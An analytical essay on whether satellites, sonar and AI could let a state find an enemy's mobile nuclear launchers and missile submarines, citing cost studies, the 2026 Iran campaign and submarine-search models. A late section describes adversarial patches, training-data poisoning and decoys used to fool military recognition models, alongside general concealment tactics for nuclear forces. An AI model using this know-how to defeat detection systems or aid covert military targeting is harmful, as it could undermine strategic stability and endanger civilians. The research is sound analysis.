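| Congressional Budget Office (2007) | 21 | $33–46 billion to build, $33–49 billion to run for 20 years | Image a given area 20–40% of the time at 1-metre resolution |
| Enlarged version | 88 | about $100–113 billion to build | Image it 75% of the time at 1 metre |
| Enlarged further | 300 | about $312–325 billion to build | Image it 75% of the time at 0.1 metre |
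| MacDonald (2021) | 50 or more | a few hundred billion dollars | Track launchers well enough for an attack |
| Small commercial radars | 2,100 | $11–21 billion for the satellites alone | Image as much ground per orbit as the original 21 |

The building costs for the two enlarged versions assume $1 billion for each satellite after the first 21, which is Fetter and Sankaran's marginal cost. MacDonald considered a more demanding question than the budget office did, because MacDonald's estimate is based on simulated attacks against both a major power and a weaker one.

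The last row scales up from today's small radar satellites. The Finnish company ICEYE builds ones that weigh 85 kilograms, cost $5 million to $10 million, and can pick out details as small as 25 centimetres. Each surveys only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as one of the $1 billion satellites in the 2007 design, so doing the same work takes 100 of them, which cost $500 million to $1 billion in total. After adjusting for inflation since 2007, coverage is perhaps one and a half to three times cheaper.

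Launch costs have fallen far more. At the Space Shuttle's price of about $65,000 a kilogram, putting 2,100 of these satellites into orbit would have cost more than $11 billion. At the $1,500 a kilogram that Fetter and Sankaran give for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, it would cost less than $300 million. Mass production could also lower the price of the satellites themselves, and AI might lower it further. SpaceX builds its Starlink communication satellites, which are three times as heavy as ICEYE's, for about $250,000 each. A radar satellite has to transmit powerful pulses and process far more data, so it may never be that cheap, but nobody has yet tried to build thousands of them.

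States are moving toward the satellite coverage needed to track mobile launchers. The world launched about 100 satellites a year between 2000 and 2010, and more than 2,800 in 2023. China launched over 400 in the two years to spring 2024, as part of an effort to use satellites for military surveillance and targeting. The US Space Development Agency is building networks of many small satellites and plans a layer that would follow mobile targets on land and at sea. These programmes serve conventional war, where finding most of the enemy's vehicles is very useful. A state could therefore acquire much of the equipment for tracking nuclear launchers without ever deciding to threaten them, so the launchers' owner would be unwise to rely on the cost of satellites for protection.

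### How launchers stay hidden

Cost estimates largely leave out what launcher crews can do in response. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a paper presented at Stanford, MacDonald (2023) objects that other scholars implicitly assume crews will operate their missiles badly. He modelled several kinds of sensor working together and found that simple changes in how crews operate can easily keep mobile missiles survivable today. Technical countermeasures, some already in use, could keep them survivable into the near future. His model partly addresses Long and Green's criticism that Li's study of Chinese missiles considered only radar satellites and left out drones, ground sensors and intercepted signals. However, it covers only remote sensing, not informants or stolen documents.

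The cheapest way for a missile crew to avoid satellites is to move when none can see it. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so the crew can learn when one will be overhead. If satellites can see an area 40 per cent of the time, they will catch 40 per cent of the journeys made by a crew that ignores their schedule, but a crew that knows the schedule can make every journey during the other 60 per cent. This seriously weakens any argument based on average coverage.

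Timing movements to avoid satellite passes works less well as the gaps between passes get shorter, and with thousands of satellites there may be no gap long enough to use. Crews then have to rely on cover. Nets that absorb or scatter radar can blur a parked launcher's outline, and a shed or tunnel hides it completely. If three launchers drive into a tunnel with several exits and one vehicle comes out, the attacker no longer knows which it is or how many are left inside, even if it tracked all three perfectly until they entered. Crews can also disguise launchers as ordinary lorries or send out decoys.

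A modest transmitter on the ground can jam a radar satellite by drowning out the echoes from the area around it. The satellite's pulse spreads out on the way down and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance. The jammer's signal travels only one way, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. Jamming only the places where missiles are hidden would reveal their general location, so the defender would have to jam many empty places too.

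Crews can make eavesdropping harder by sending messages in very short bursts or using buried telephone lines. Long and Green doubt that a nuclear force could operate this way for long. A launcher that has to stop at a telephone socket is less mobile, its orders may arrive late, and an attack could cut the line. This objection matters most for a state that plans to launch on warning. A state willing to wait a day to retaliate can manage with little communication, provided that its crews can still receive the order after an attack.

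The defender could also attack the satellites. Fetter and Sankaran cite Russian and Chinese plans to disrupt US tracking of mobile targets. Such attacks would have worked well against the 21 large satellites of the 2007 design, but losing ten of 2,100 small ones would hardly matter, and SpaceX already launches about 60 Starlink satellites on one rocket. Attacking satellites would also almost certainly look like preparation for war, and might provoke the strike the defender feared.

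### The hunts for Iraqi and Iranian launchers

No one has hunted nuclear launchers in a war, but militaries have hunted conventional ones on a large scale. In 1991 coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scuds in 43 days. According to Loss, aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 80 launchers, which the official survey of the air war could not confirm, and special forces claimed about 20 more.

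Long and Green call the Scud hunt a misleading guide to nuclear war. The coalition had not mapped the Scuds' launch sites and hiding places, whereas the United States had spent years studying Soviet missiles. Iraqi crews relied on telephone lines and couriers, which left little to intercept. A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25. The coalition also used conventional bombs, which have to land close to their target, and its pilots took few risks to destroy a weapon that was more of a political problem than a military one. Most of these objections are persuasive, and the technology of 1991 is now very old. But the point about telephone lines supports the defender's case as much as the attacker's, because it shows that radio silence worked.

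The recent campaign against Iran removes several of the objections. American stealth drones were flying over Iran by 2011, and Israel fought Iran's missile force in June 2025. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and President Trump soon listed destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities among his aims (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). By 6 April, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, including missile sites (CENTCOM, 2026, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*).

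At the start of April, Trump said that "very few" Iranian rocket launchers were left (ANI, 2026). The same week, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN that American intelligence thought roughly half of Iran's missile launchers were intact after five weeks of daily strikes. According to *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (Kogan, 2026), this half included launchers that the strikes had buried but not destroyed.

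By May, estimates of Iran's surviving missile forces were higher. Kyiv Post's *US Intel Says Iran Retains Most Missile Sites* summarises a New York Times report that Iran had kept about 70 per cent of both its mobile launchers and its missiles, that about 90 per cent of its underground missile facilities were at least partly working, and that it had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* says the Washington Post had put the share of launchers that survived at about 75 per cent.

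All these figures come from unnamed officials describing classified assessments, and none is a confirmed count of wrecked launchers. If the April figure already included the buried launchers, Iran could not have raised it by digging them out, so the increase from April to May must have come from repairs, new launchers or mistakes in the earlier count.

The dispute over how many missiles Iran had left, as distinct from launchers, went on for months. In June Trump said that 22 per cent of the missile arsenal was left, ANI reported in *US Hits Iran Radar Sites; Trump Says Missile Arsenal Down to 22%* (2026). In November the American estimate was 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half of the pre-war stock, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Ben Ari (2026) on the Israeli news site ynet. Some of those missiles may be new, since an Israeli official warned in the same article that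 Iran was rearming. But a range of 1,000 missiles is very wide for an arsenal that two of the world's best intelligence services had watched and helped to bomb.

The attackers in Iran had advantages that a nuclear first strike against Russia or China would lack. Their aircraft could return day after day to check the results and strike again, and every Iranian missile launch helped reveal a launcher's location. A splendid first strike has to work without that help, because the first launch by a surviving crew would mean it had failed.

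In other ways, the comparison understates a nuclear attacker's chances. A nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher in the open from much farther away than a conventional bomb can, and it has a better chance of wrecking a tunnel. Iran also expected to be attacked, while a surprise strike might catch most of a rival's launchers in their garages. The Iranian campaign is therefore weak evidence about how many launchers nuclear weapons could destroy, but better evidence about how well a government can count launchers. American estimates of the share that survived rose from about half to about three-quarters in little more than a month, even though the attackers controlled the air and Iran's missile force was the most closely watched in the Middle East.

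## Finding ballistic missile submarines

Unlike a missile truck, a submarine on patrol does not have to find cover, because radio waves and light do not travel far in seawater. Seawater absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity. The pulses of an imaging radar penetrate only about a centimetre. Radio waves ten kilometres or more in length reach a few tens of metres down, so a government can use them to send orders to its submarines, but they are much too long to form an image of one. Blue-green light goes deeper, and Pimpale puts the limit for detecting a submarine by laser at about 200 metres.

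Sound can carry for hundreds of kilometres underwater. It travels fast in the warm water near the surface, more slowly as the water cools with depth, and fast again further down, where the pressure is high. Sound bends towards the depth where it travels slowest, so much of it stays trapped in a layer around that depth, called the deep sound channel, and keeps its strength over long distances. Only low-frequency sound carries this far, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, and along the way the ocean distorts it and shipping adds noise.

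### Listening for a submarine

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It doesn't reveal the listener's presence, but it gives only the submarine's direction. To estimate the distance, the listener has to manoeuvre and see how the direction changes. Navies have made their submarines much quieter, for example by mounting machinery so that its vibration does not reach the hull. Stefanick writes that passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking for all submarines, even though sonar has improved. In 2009 the British ballistic missile submarine HMS Vanguard collided with its French counterpart Le Triomphant in the Atlantic.

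Detection range depends heavily on a submarine's speed, and a missile submarine on patrol has little reason to move fast. In 2021 Chinese naval researchers calculated the range of American microphones near the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide passage between the East China Sea and the Pacific. They estimated, in figures Stefanick reproduces, that a long array on the seabed would detect a fast submarine at 50 to 90 kilometres and a slow one at 5 to 63. An array towed behind a ship would detect the slow one at only 1 to 6 kilometres.

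Detecting submarines by sound also depends on local conditions. Background noise in the deep part of the South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Near Hainan, a small change in direction can weaken a sound by an extra 20 to 30 decibels, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in power.

Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. Pimpale estimates that low-frequency active sonar has a range of 50 to 100 kilometres, though the exact figures are secret. Because the sound has to travel to the submarine and back, a submarine can usually detect the sonar from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine, so its crew can avoid it. Sound-absorbing coatings weaken the echo further.

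Software can make either kind of sonar more sensitive, but it still has to trade missed targets against false alarms. Suppose that background noise varies around zero with a standard deviation of one unit, that a distant submarine adds three units, and that the software checks a million combinations of direction, frequency and time each hour. If it reports everything above three units, it detects the submarine half the time and raises about 1,350 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold to five units reduces false alarms to one every three or four hours, but the software then detects the submarine only 2 per cent of the time.

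Listening for longer helps because it averages out random noise but not a steady signal. With about five and a half times as much independent data, the software could keep the stricter setting and detect the submarine 98 per cent of the time. This works only while the submarine stays within range and the ocean carries its sound consistently. Longer arrays have similar limits, and Stefanick doubts that better processing can fully make up for quieter submarines.

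### How long a search takes

A searcher that detects everything within 10 kilometres on either side sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide. If the submarine stayed still, the searcher could cover the whole area in parallel strips, as if mowing a lawn, and would be certain to find it by the end. A moving submarine may wander into water that the searcher has already covered. If it moves at random, the probability that the searcher has found it after time *t* is

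P(t) = 1 − exp(−wvt/A)

where *w* is the width of the strip, *v* the searcher's speed and *A* the area. One exhaustive sweep takes a time of *A/wv*, and by then a random search has a 63 per cent chance of success. The chance reaches 95 per cent after three times as long and 99 per cent after 4.6 times as long. It never reaches 100 per cent, because however long the submarine has escaped so far, it has the same 37 per cent chance of escaping the next sweep.

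Stefanick applies this to a case that favours the hunter. Five submarines patrol five separate areas of 600,000 square kilometres each, and the United States knows the boundaries. In each area, two American attack submarines, the kind built to hunt ships and other submarines, search at 10 kilometres an hour. They detect everything within 10 kilometres and never have a false alarm. Together they sweep 400 square kilometres an hour, so covering the area once takes 1,500 hours, or about 63 days, but they need about six months for a 95 per cent chance of finding the moving submarine. The chance of having found all five submarines is about 10 per cent after 60 days and still only 77 per cent after six months.

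AI could help by widening the strip. If better software doubled the detection range, every search time in the example would halve. But reaching a 99 per cent chance of having found all five submarines would take about 390 days at the original range, and 39 days even if the range grew tenfold to 100 kilometres. The attacker would also have to follow each submarine it found until it had found the rest.

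### The Cold War precedent

An attacker can avoid having to search for submarines by following them out of port or waiting where they have to pass. The United States did both to the Soviet Union, as Long and Green recount in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*. The first Soviet submarine-launched missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to sail from their northern bases through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to threaten American cities. The US Navy laid a network of seabed microphones, SOSUS, which used the deep sound channel to detect submarines hundreds of miles away. SOSUS gave only a rough position, but this was enough to direct aircraft and attack submarines to the area. A quiet American submarine could then secretly follow its target, sometimes for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet ones they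 were following.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced the Delta class of submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters close to home. The Deltas did not have to pass through the Greenland-Iceland-UK gap, the Soviet navy could protect them, and the shallow water near their bases had no deep sound channel. Western analysts called these waters bastions.

Tracking became harder but did not stop. The US Navy towed long arrays of underwater microphones closer to the bastions, developed others that it could lay at short notice, and tried to pick up Deltas as they left port. It also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

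This is the best public evidence that a navy can locate most of a rival's missile submarines at once, and it counts against the view that doing so is impossible in principle. But Jeremiah was describing only one ocean, and he claimed only that the Navy could have done "something quite serious" to the Soviet force. The achievement also depended on noisy Soviet submarines and a large American fleet. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022. Pimpale, who thinks AI could make submarines vulnerable again, accepts that the United States has probably lost the ability to track Russian and Chinese submarines with high confidence.

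### Why home waters favour the defender

Russia still relies on bastions, and China operates similarly. Stefanick, who has researched undersea warfare since 1985, argues that new technology will do more to protect submarines there than to expose them. Anti-submarine warfare means finding, following and, in war, destroying submarines. The hunter must search an area, detect a signal, locate and identify its source, and then track the submarine, perhaps for months. The defender can interfere with each of these steps.

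Decoys make submarines harder to identify. A defender can record one of its own submarines and play the recording through an underwater loudspeaker. Shallow water makes the recording more convincing by filtering out the high frequencies that would help a distant listener tell it from a real submarine. Russia has advertised an underwater drone, the Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and travel 1,400 kilometres. If a hunter meets a decoy after every ten hours of searching and needs five hours to rule it out, the search takes 50% longer, so the six months in Stefanick's example become nine.

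Jamming and sabotage interfere with tracking. Software detects faint targets best when it combines raw data from many sensors before deciding whether anything is there, and AI should excel at this kind of sensor fusion. But pooling raw data requires far more communication than letting each sensor decide for itself and send only a brief message with a position and a time. An enemy can disrupt the communication links. Stefanick points to a Norwegian undersea surveillance network whose cables had been cut, according to a 2021 report.

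After finding a submarine, a hunter has to follow it. Passive sonar gives only the target's direction, so the hunter must be able to move faster than the target without becoming noisy. American submarines could follow Soviet ones this way during the Cold War, but Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain so large an advantage over Russia or China.

Meanwhile, the defender is searching for the intruders. Its seabed sensors and patrols find them at random, just as intruders find missile submarines, and the side with the higher detection rate will usually succeed first. If the defender's rate is three times the intruder's, the defender has a 75 per cent chance of making the first detection. It can raise its rate by adding sensors, which are much easier to power, connect and repair near its own coast. It can also use active sonar freely, because it doesn't need to hide, and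 it can lay mines and send out aircraft. If a missile submarine's crew suspects that it is being followed, it can lead the follower past a line of friendly sensors, a tactic Cold War analysts called delousing.

Stefanick concludes that ballistic missile submarines are likely to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least the next 20 years. Stefanick is most confident about American submarines, judging them essentially invulnerable at sea. The reliability of Russian and Chinese submarines depends partly on how many attack submarines the United States commits to hunting them, and how early. Stefanick accepts that the most plausible way to threaten submarines in a bastion is to follow them continuously from peacetime, which would avoid a long search. But this would tie up a large share of American attack submarines, which would also be urgently needed in a war over Taiwan to sink Chinese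 ships and protect aircraft carriers, among other tasks.

### Neural networks and sonar

Stefanick examines deep neural networks, programs that learn patterns from large numbers of examples, because much of the public debate assumes that AI will solve these problems. With enough data, these networks can classify sounds better than older methods, and they work best when combined with models of ocean physics. But the published systems still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise, and no comprehensive study shows how well they work when noise and sound transmission vary by place or over time.

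Stefanick expects the defender to gain more from these networks. Fixed microphones in home waters can record the background continuously, and the defender knows which of its own vessels were passing at the time, so it has more correctly labelled examples to learn from than an intruder does. Generative AI could also make decoys more convincing, although this would be a modest improvement on simply playing back a recording.

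Specialists in machine learning are more enthusiastic. *A Comprehensive Survey on Underwater Acoustic Target Positioning and Tracking* (2025) calls deep learning "transformative" and describes networks that recognise ships by their noise, including one that became more accurate when its developers generated artificial training examples. In *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection*, Zhang, Zhang and Yang (2025) report robust results under difficult conditions, but note that a shortage of underwater data hinders training. They recommend simulation and transfer learning, in which a model reuses what it learned on a related task. A navy with decades of secret recordings would have much more data than these researchers, but it would still have few examples of a new class of submarine, or of tactics that a rival was saving for war.

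*From Signals to Evidence* (2026) uses a large language model to determine whether a passive sonar recording contains a target, give the target's direction and explain the answer. In one example, the target is 25 kilometres away and its sound is as strong as the background noise. A quiet missile submarine at that distance would be much fainter.

### The case for transparent oceans

Pimpale agrees that no country today could plausibly find all of another's submarines, and that better sonar alone will not change this. But he argues that several imperfect methods could succeed together. Most of the missing work is in signal processing, sensor fusion, drone autonomy and simulated physics, which AI could speed up more than it could shipbuilding. A country with a large enough lead in AI might therefore build a surveillance system combining these methods in two to four years, while its rival would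 need at least five to seven to bring a new submarine into service. Satellites can already detect submarines in port, so an attacker who struck without warning in peacetime would have to find only the few at sea.

Pimpale and Stefanick disagree more about the competition between states than about the ocean. Stefanick expects rivals' technology to improve roughly in parallel, so that each side develops countermeasures to the other's new sensors. Pimpale expects one side to pull far ahead. Even then, whether that side could find the other's submarines would depend on what its sensors can physically detect.

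#### Wakes

A moving submarine raises waves on the surface, and satellite radar might detect them. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast submarine makes waves with an amplitude of 0.1 to 0.2 metres. A radar satellite might detect these if it concentrated on a small area, but its operators would already have to know where to point it. When it scans a wide area, its resolution is about ten times worse. A submarine travelling at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves.

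A slow submarine makes short waves, which do not reach far through the water. Waves that keep pace with a vessel moving at speed *v* have a wavelength of 2π*v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 knots this is about 4 metres. The disturbance shrinks roughly 500-fold for every wavelength of depth, so nothing measurable reaches the surface from a submarine 100 metres down, a depth of more than 20 wavelengths. At 20 knots the wavelength is 68 metres, and a submarine 50 metres down is less than one wavelength deep.

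This calculation does not cover turbulence or the warm water that a reactor leaves behind, which are also part of Pimpale's case. Submarines also create internal waves, which travel below the surface between layers of water of different density. Any of these effects may spread upwards and show at the surface some distance behind the submarine. Stefanick accepts that radar can sometimes detect such effects, but finds no evidence that it can do so reliably when the submarine is deep and slow. In a Chinese simulation that Stefanick quotes, the chance of detection fell dramatically when the submarine was deeper or slower, or the wind was stronger. The two sceptical studies are not fully independent, because Fetter and Sankaran take their wave heights from a book that Stefanick published in 1987.

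A recent experiment gives some support to both sides. *Revealing Imaging Characteristics of Thermal Wakes from Underwater Vehicles Without Cooling-Water Discharge* (2026) presents 161,485 infrared images of the wakes of small underwater drones, collected over three years. The individual swirls in a wake were statistically identical to swirls made by the wind, and standard detection programs failed systematically. The wake as a whole was distinguishable, because it followed the drone's path while the background followed the wind. Neural networks are good at learning to recognise large, faint patterns, so a better detector seems possible. But infrared cameras cannot see through cloud, and the clarity of a wake depends on a thin layer of cool surface water that varies with place and season. The results are also hard to extrapolate to a missile submarine, which is far larger than these drones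 and gives off heat from its reactor, but can travel much deeper.

#### Magnetic sensing

A submarine's steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field. The distortion passes through water easily but weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive has only ten times the range. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that conventional instruments can detect a submarine with low residual magnetism at a few hundred metres. Superconducting sensors, which use quantum effects, could extend this to a few kilometres, and an instrument at the theoretical limit of sensitivity might reach 10 kilometres. Pimpale cites a Chinese superconducting detector from 2017 with a range of 6 kilometres.

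Those ranges depend on removing natural fluctuations in the earth's magnetic field, which are many orders of magnitude larger than the faintest signals such a sensor can register. American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and stay within range of targets in Russia. Even with a reliable sensor range of 5 kilometres, scanning all of it once a day would take about 10,000 drone aircraft or 100,000 underwater drones, all operating continuously. The sensors would be more useful across a strait, or for following a submarine already found, although its owner could release hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys.

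Seawater conducts electricity, so the waves behind a vessel create a weak magnetic signal as they move through the earth's field. *Vessel Length Estimation from Magnetic Wake Signature* (2025) uses a neural network to analyse this signal. The usual magnetic countermeasures, demagnetising the hull or making it from non-metallic material, would not remove it. But the signal closely follows the surface waves, so a deep, slow submarine should produce very little of it.

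#### Lasers and neutrinos

Lidar measures the reflections of laser pulses, and a satellite could use it to look for a submarine's hull. This would work however slowly the submarine moved. Pimpale reports that China is developing a version that could reach a depth of 500 metres. Clouds block the laser, but Pimpale notes that an attacker could wait for a clear day. Cloud covers 50 to 80 per cent of the Taiwan Strait on average. If five submarines were far enough apart for their weather to be independent, and each was under cloud 65 per cent of the time, all five would be under clear sky at once for a total of about two days a year.

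Coverage is a bigger problem. Stefanick calculates that a satellite moving at 7 kilometres a second would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a 10-metre-wide submarine three times as it passed over. This would take a laser of about 2 kilowatts, which is powerful but imaginable. However, a beam covering a strip 10 metres wide would scan only about 6,000 square kilometres a day. Scanning the American patrol area once a day would take some 50,000 such beams, even if none ever passed over land. Any other object of similar size would also set off a false alarm, and a fairly weak light source at the surface, pointed upwards, could drown out the reflection.

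Pimpale's most speculative suggestion is to detect neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits in huge numbers and that no shielding can stop. They pass through detectors almost as easily, which is why Super-Kamiokande, a neutrino detector in Japan, contains 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale takes encouragement from a recent experiment that detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only 3 kilograms. But the number of neutrinos reaching a detector falls with the square of its distance from the reactor, so 250,000 times fewer arrive at 10 kilometres than at 20 metres. Pimpale hopes that quantum effects could make detectors vastly more sensitive, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is physically possible.

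#### Underwater drones

Drones could search for submarines or follow ones that other sensors had found. AI would help them most by letting them avoid obstacles, interpret sonar and make decisions without a crew. Their energy supply is harder to improve with software. A missile submarine can easily outlast a large drone with an advanced hydrogen power system, whose range in a Chinese study was about 2,800 kilometres at 9 kilometres an hour but only 560 kilometres at twice that speed.

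The drones could follow the submarine in relays, but its route would not be known in advance, so fresh drones would have to be waiting everywhere. Stefanick assumes that they can signal to one another over 10 kilometres, which is generous for signals that must not reveal the drones. At that range, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, plus replacements for those in transit or under repair. AI might make drones cheap enough to build in such numbers, but lower costs would not make their signals harder to detect.

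Pimpale proposes small nuclear reactors to solve the energy problem. Stefanick replies that a nuclear drone would need the same quieting as a modern submarine, which would push its size and cost towards those of an attack submarine. Both expect the defender to lure drones past its own sensors.

### Which submarines are most exposed

These obstacles protect some countries more than others. American missile submarines are probably the quietest in the world and sail straight into open ocean. Ten hunters with the detection range and speed of those in Stefanick's example would take about 17 years to complete one exhaustive sweep of the whole 300 million square kilometres. An attacker would need to search from the air or from space, but those methods work worst against deep, slow submarines.

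Russia's bastions in the Barents Sea, the Kara Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk cover only about 3 million square kilometres. Since Finland joined NATO, some of northern Russia's most sensitive submarine bases have been within 200 kilometres of the alliance's territory. But Russia's newest missile submarines may be almost as quiet as American ones, and sea ice can hide them from satellite radar and lidar.

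China's submarines are probably easier to detect, though the evidence conflicts. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated China's Jin class easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, while a Chinese source claimed that the Jin was as quiet as the American Los Angeles class. Later versions seem to be quieter. In 2018 James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the Navy to be highly certain of finding them once a crisis began. China's home waters are shallow in many places. Shallow water makes sonar less effective but lets wakes reach the surface more easily, so radar is a greater danger to Chinese submarines than to American ones.

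Britain and France have quiet submarines and direct access to the Atlantic, but each has only four boats and sends them out from a single base. An attacker would therefore have few submarines to find and would know where every patrol began. The danger is greatest for Britain, because its deployed weapons are all on one patrolling submarine, and an enemy that followed it out of port would know where they were.

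## Decoys, disguise and other ways to mislead AI analysis

A state can hide a launcher under a net or in a tunnel, but it can also mislead an attacker about what it sees. A decoy is an object or signal that imitates a real weapon. Anti-simulation means disguising a real weapon as something ordinary.

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 100,000 lorries of about the same size. The attacker's software flags 99 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the lorries, so it flags 99 launchers and 100 lorries. A flagged vehicle therefore has about a 50 per cent chance of being a launcher. The table shows how this changes if the owner hides half the launchers, adds 400 decoys that the software flags as often as real launchers, or disguises every launcher so well that the software treats it as a lorry.

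| What the owner does | Launchers flagged | False reports | Chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 | 100 | 50% | 1 |
| Hides 50 launchers | about 50 | 100 | 33% | about 50 |
| Adds 400 decoys | 99 | 496 | 17% | 1 |
| Disguises all 100 launchers | about 0 | 100 | 0.1% | about 100 |

Hidden launchers are missing from the attacker's list, so striking everything on the list leaves them intact. With decoys, 99 of the 100 launchers are still on the list, and an attacker with enough warheads could strike all 595 reported positions. That might be feasible while the vehicles are parked. If they had warning and scattered, covering each one with three dozen warheads would take more than 21,000 warheads.

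Disguise weakens detection the most. If the disguise is perfect, a flagged vehicle is no more likely to be a launcher than any other lorry, so the software is useless. Even an imperfect disguise helps a great deal. If the software still flagged 10 per cent of the disguised launchers, a flagged vehicle would have a 9 per cent chance of being a launcher, and the other 90 launchers would be missing from the list.

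### Disguise on the road and on the radio

Fetter and Sankaran describe a 1980s Soviet project to put a long-range missile and its launcher inside a vehicle that would have looked exactly like a common semi-truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Hundreds of thousands of such trucks were on Soviet roads, and even the sharpest satellite pictures could not have distinguished them from the missile trucks. The details are uncertain because Fetter and Sankaran's only sources are two articles on Topwar, a Russian military website, but the idea needs no exotic technology.

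Disguising a missile launcher as a lorry constrains its owner. A loaded lorry is far lighter than an SS-25, so the missile would have to be much smaller. The usual escort of support vehicles would make the launcher stand out, but without an escort it would be easier to steal or sabotage. The crew would also have to drive like lorry drivers, because an attacker who studied routines would notice a lorry that left a missile base and returned without stopping at a warehouse.

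A state could also mislead an adversary with false radio signals. Intercepted messages were important in the American hunt for Soviet launchers, and groups of satellites can now locate a transmitter by comparing the signals they receive. Fetter and Sankaran point out that generative AI could produce large numbers of false transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones, and that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. With 300 decoys for each of 100 launchers, an eavesdropper would have to sort through 30,100 transmitters.

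Other sensors would rule out some of these decoy transmitters, since a lone transmitter in an empty field is not a launcher. The owner would have to put many of them on vehicles or in places where a launcher could be hiding, which costs more. The force's crews also need a way to recognise real orders among the false traffic, such as a secret key, and an attacker who stole the key could ignore the decoys.

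### How a recognition model goes wrong

A country can mislead a recognition model by showing it something unlike its training examples, a deliberate form of distribution shift. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that China parades many of its launchers through Beijing, and that a rival could train software on the pictures. A launcher disguised with a false cargo body in wartime would not look like the ones in those pictures.

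A second method is to alter the input to exploit the model itself. Anyone who has a model's internal parameters can calculate which small changes to a picture will push its answer furthest towards a mistake. Researchers call the result an adversarial example. In one case from 2018, a pattern on a 3D-printed turtle led an image classifier to label the turtle a rifle.

An opponent can also corrupt the training data. Winter-Levy suggests that America's rivals could manipulate their own missile tests so that American missile-defence software learns from misleading data. A launcher force could do the same during exercises. If its launchers always travelled with a particular type of trailer, a model might learn to identify them by the trailer, which the crews could leave behind in a war.

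*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study from the early 2020s by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, tested how well adversarial examples would hide a valuable target from military AI. The team began with a small image classifier that was right 73 per cent of the time on ordinary pictures. With complete knowledge of the model, they reduced its accuracy to 8 per cent. Keeping the model and its training data secret protected it very little, because the team could build a substitute, design the attack against that, and still reduce the original model's accuracy to 18 per cent.

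The attack worked much less well outdoors. The team designed colourful patches against three object-detection models, and in digital tests these reduced detection almost to zero. The team then printed the patches, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patches could disrupt detection at low altitude, but above about 100 feet the camera no longer showed the pattern clearly and the effect disappeared. At realistic surveillance distances, the patches would have to be at least the size of football fields. Video makes hiding even harder, because an attack that worked on 99 per cent of frames would expose the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds.

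Radar was no easier to fool. In a simulation, putting a foot-wide metal reflector on each vehicle lowered a detection model's average precision, a combined measure of how well it finds and identifies objects, from 57 to 32 per cent. Retraining the model on pictures with reflectors raised its average precision to 56 per cent. Crude methods did better against voice recognition. A sophisticated adversarial attack cut a speaker-identification program's accuracy from 82 to 70 per cent, but simply lowering the recording's sampling rate cut it to 32 per cent.

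Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects were less dangerous to the US military than academic research implied, and that ordinary deception was often cheaper and more effective. Their percentages describe small models that are now obsolete. But a pattern too fine for a satellite to resolve cannot affect any software that analyses its pictures, however good the model is. They did not test decoys, which work by adding false reports.

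China's military is practising that kind of deception. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an exercise in the Gobi Desert in which the Blue Force seemed to have destroyed the Red Force's artillery. Red had put out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting led it to fire at these false targets, which revealed the positions of its own guns, and it lost more than half of its firing units. Exercises can make the winning side's ideas look better than they are, and this one involved artillery, not nuclear forces. But it shows a whole targeting system failing, including the people in it, whereas the RAND experiments tested only models.

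### Geist's argument that AI helps the hider

In 1996 General Ronald Fogelman, the head of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible in the first quarter of the 21st century to find, track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. The hunt for Iran's launchers in 2026, just after that period ended, fell well short of his prediction. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that such hopes keep failing for reasons that faster computers will not remove.

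Geist expects AI to make deception more effective, which would help nuclear deterrence survive. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike.

*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) starts from the premise that much of the data is unreliable, because sensors fail and an enemy plants false information. Lin explains that an analyst needs a theory about which data to trust, and that more data cannot fully supply this theory because it may be unreliable too. If the theory is wrong, the analysis may be worse than if the analyst had taken everything at face value.

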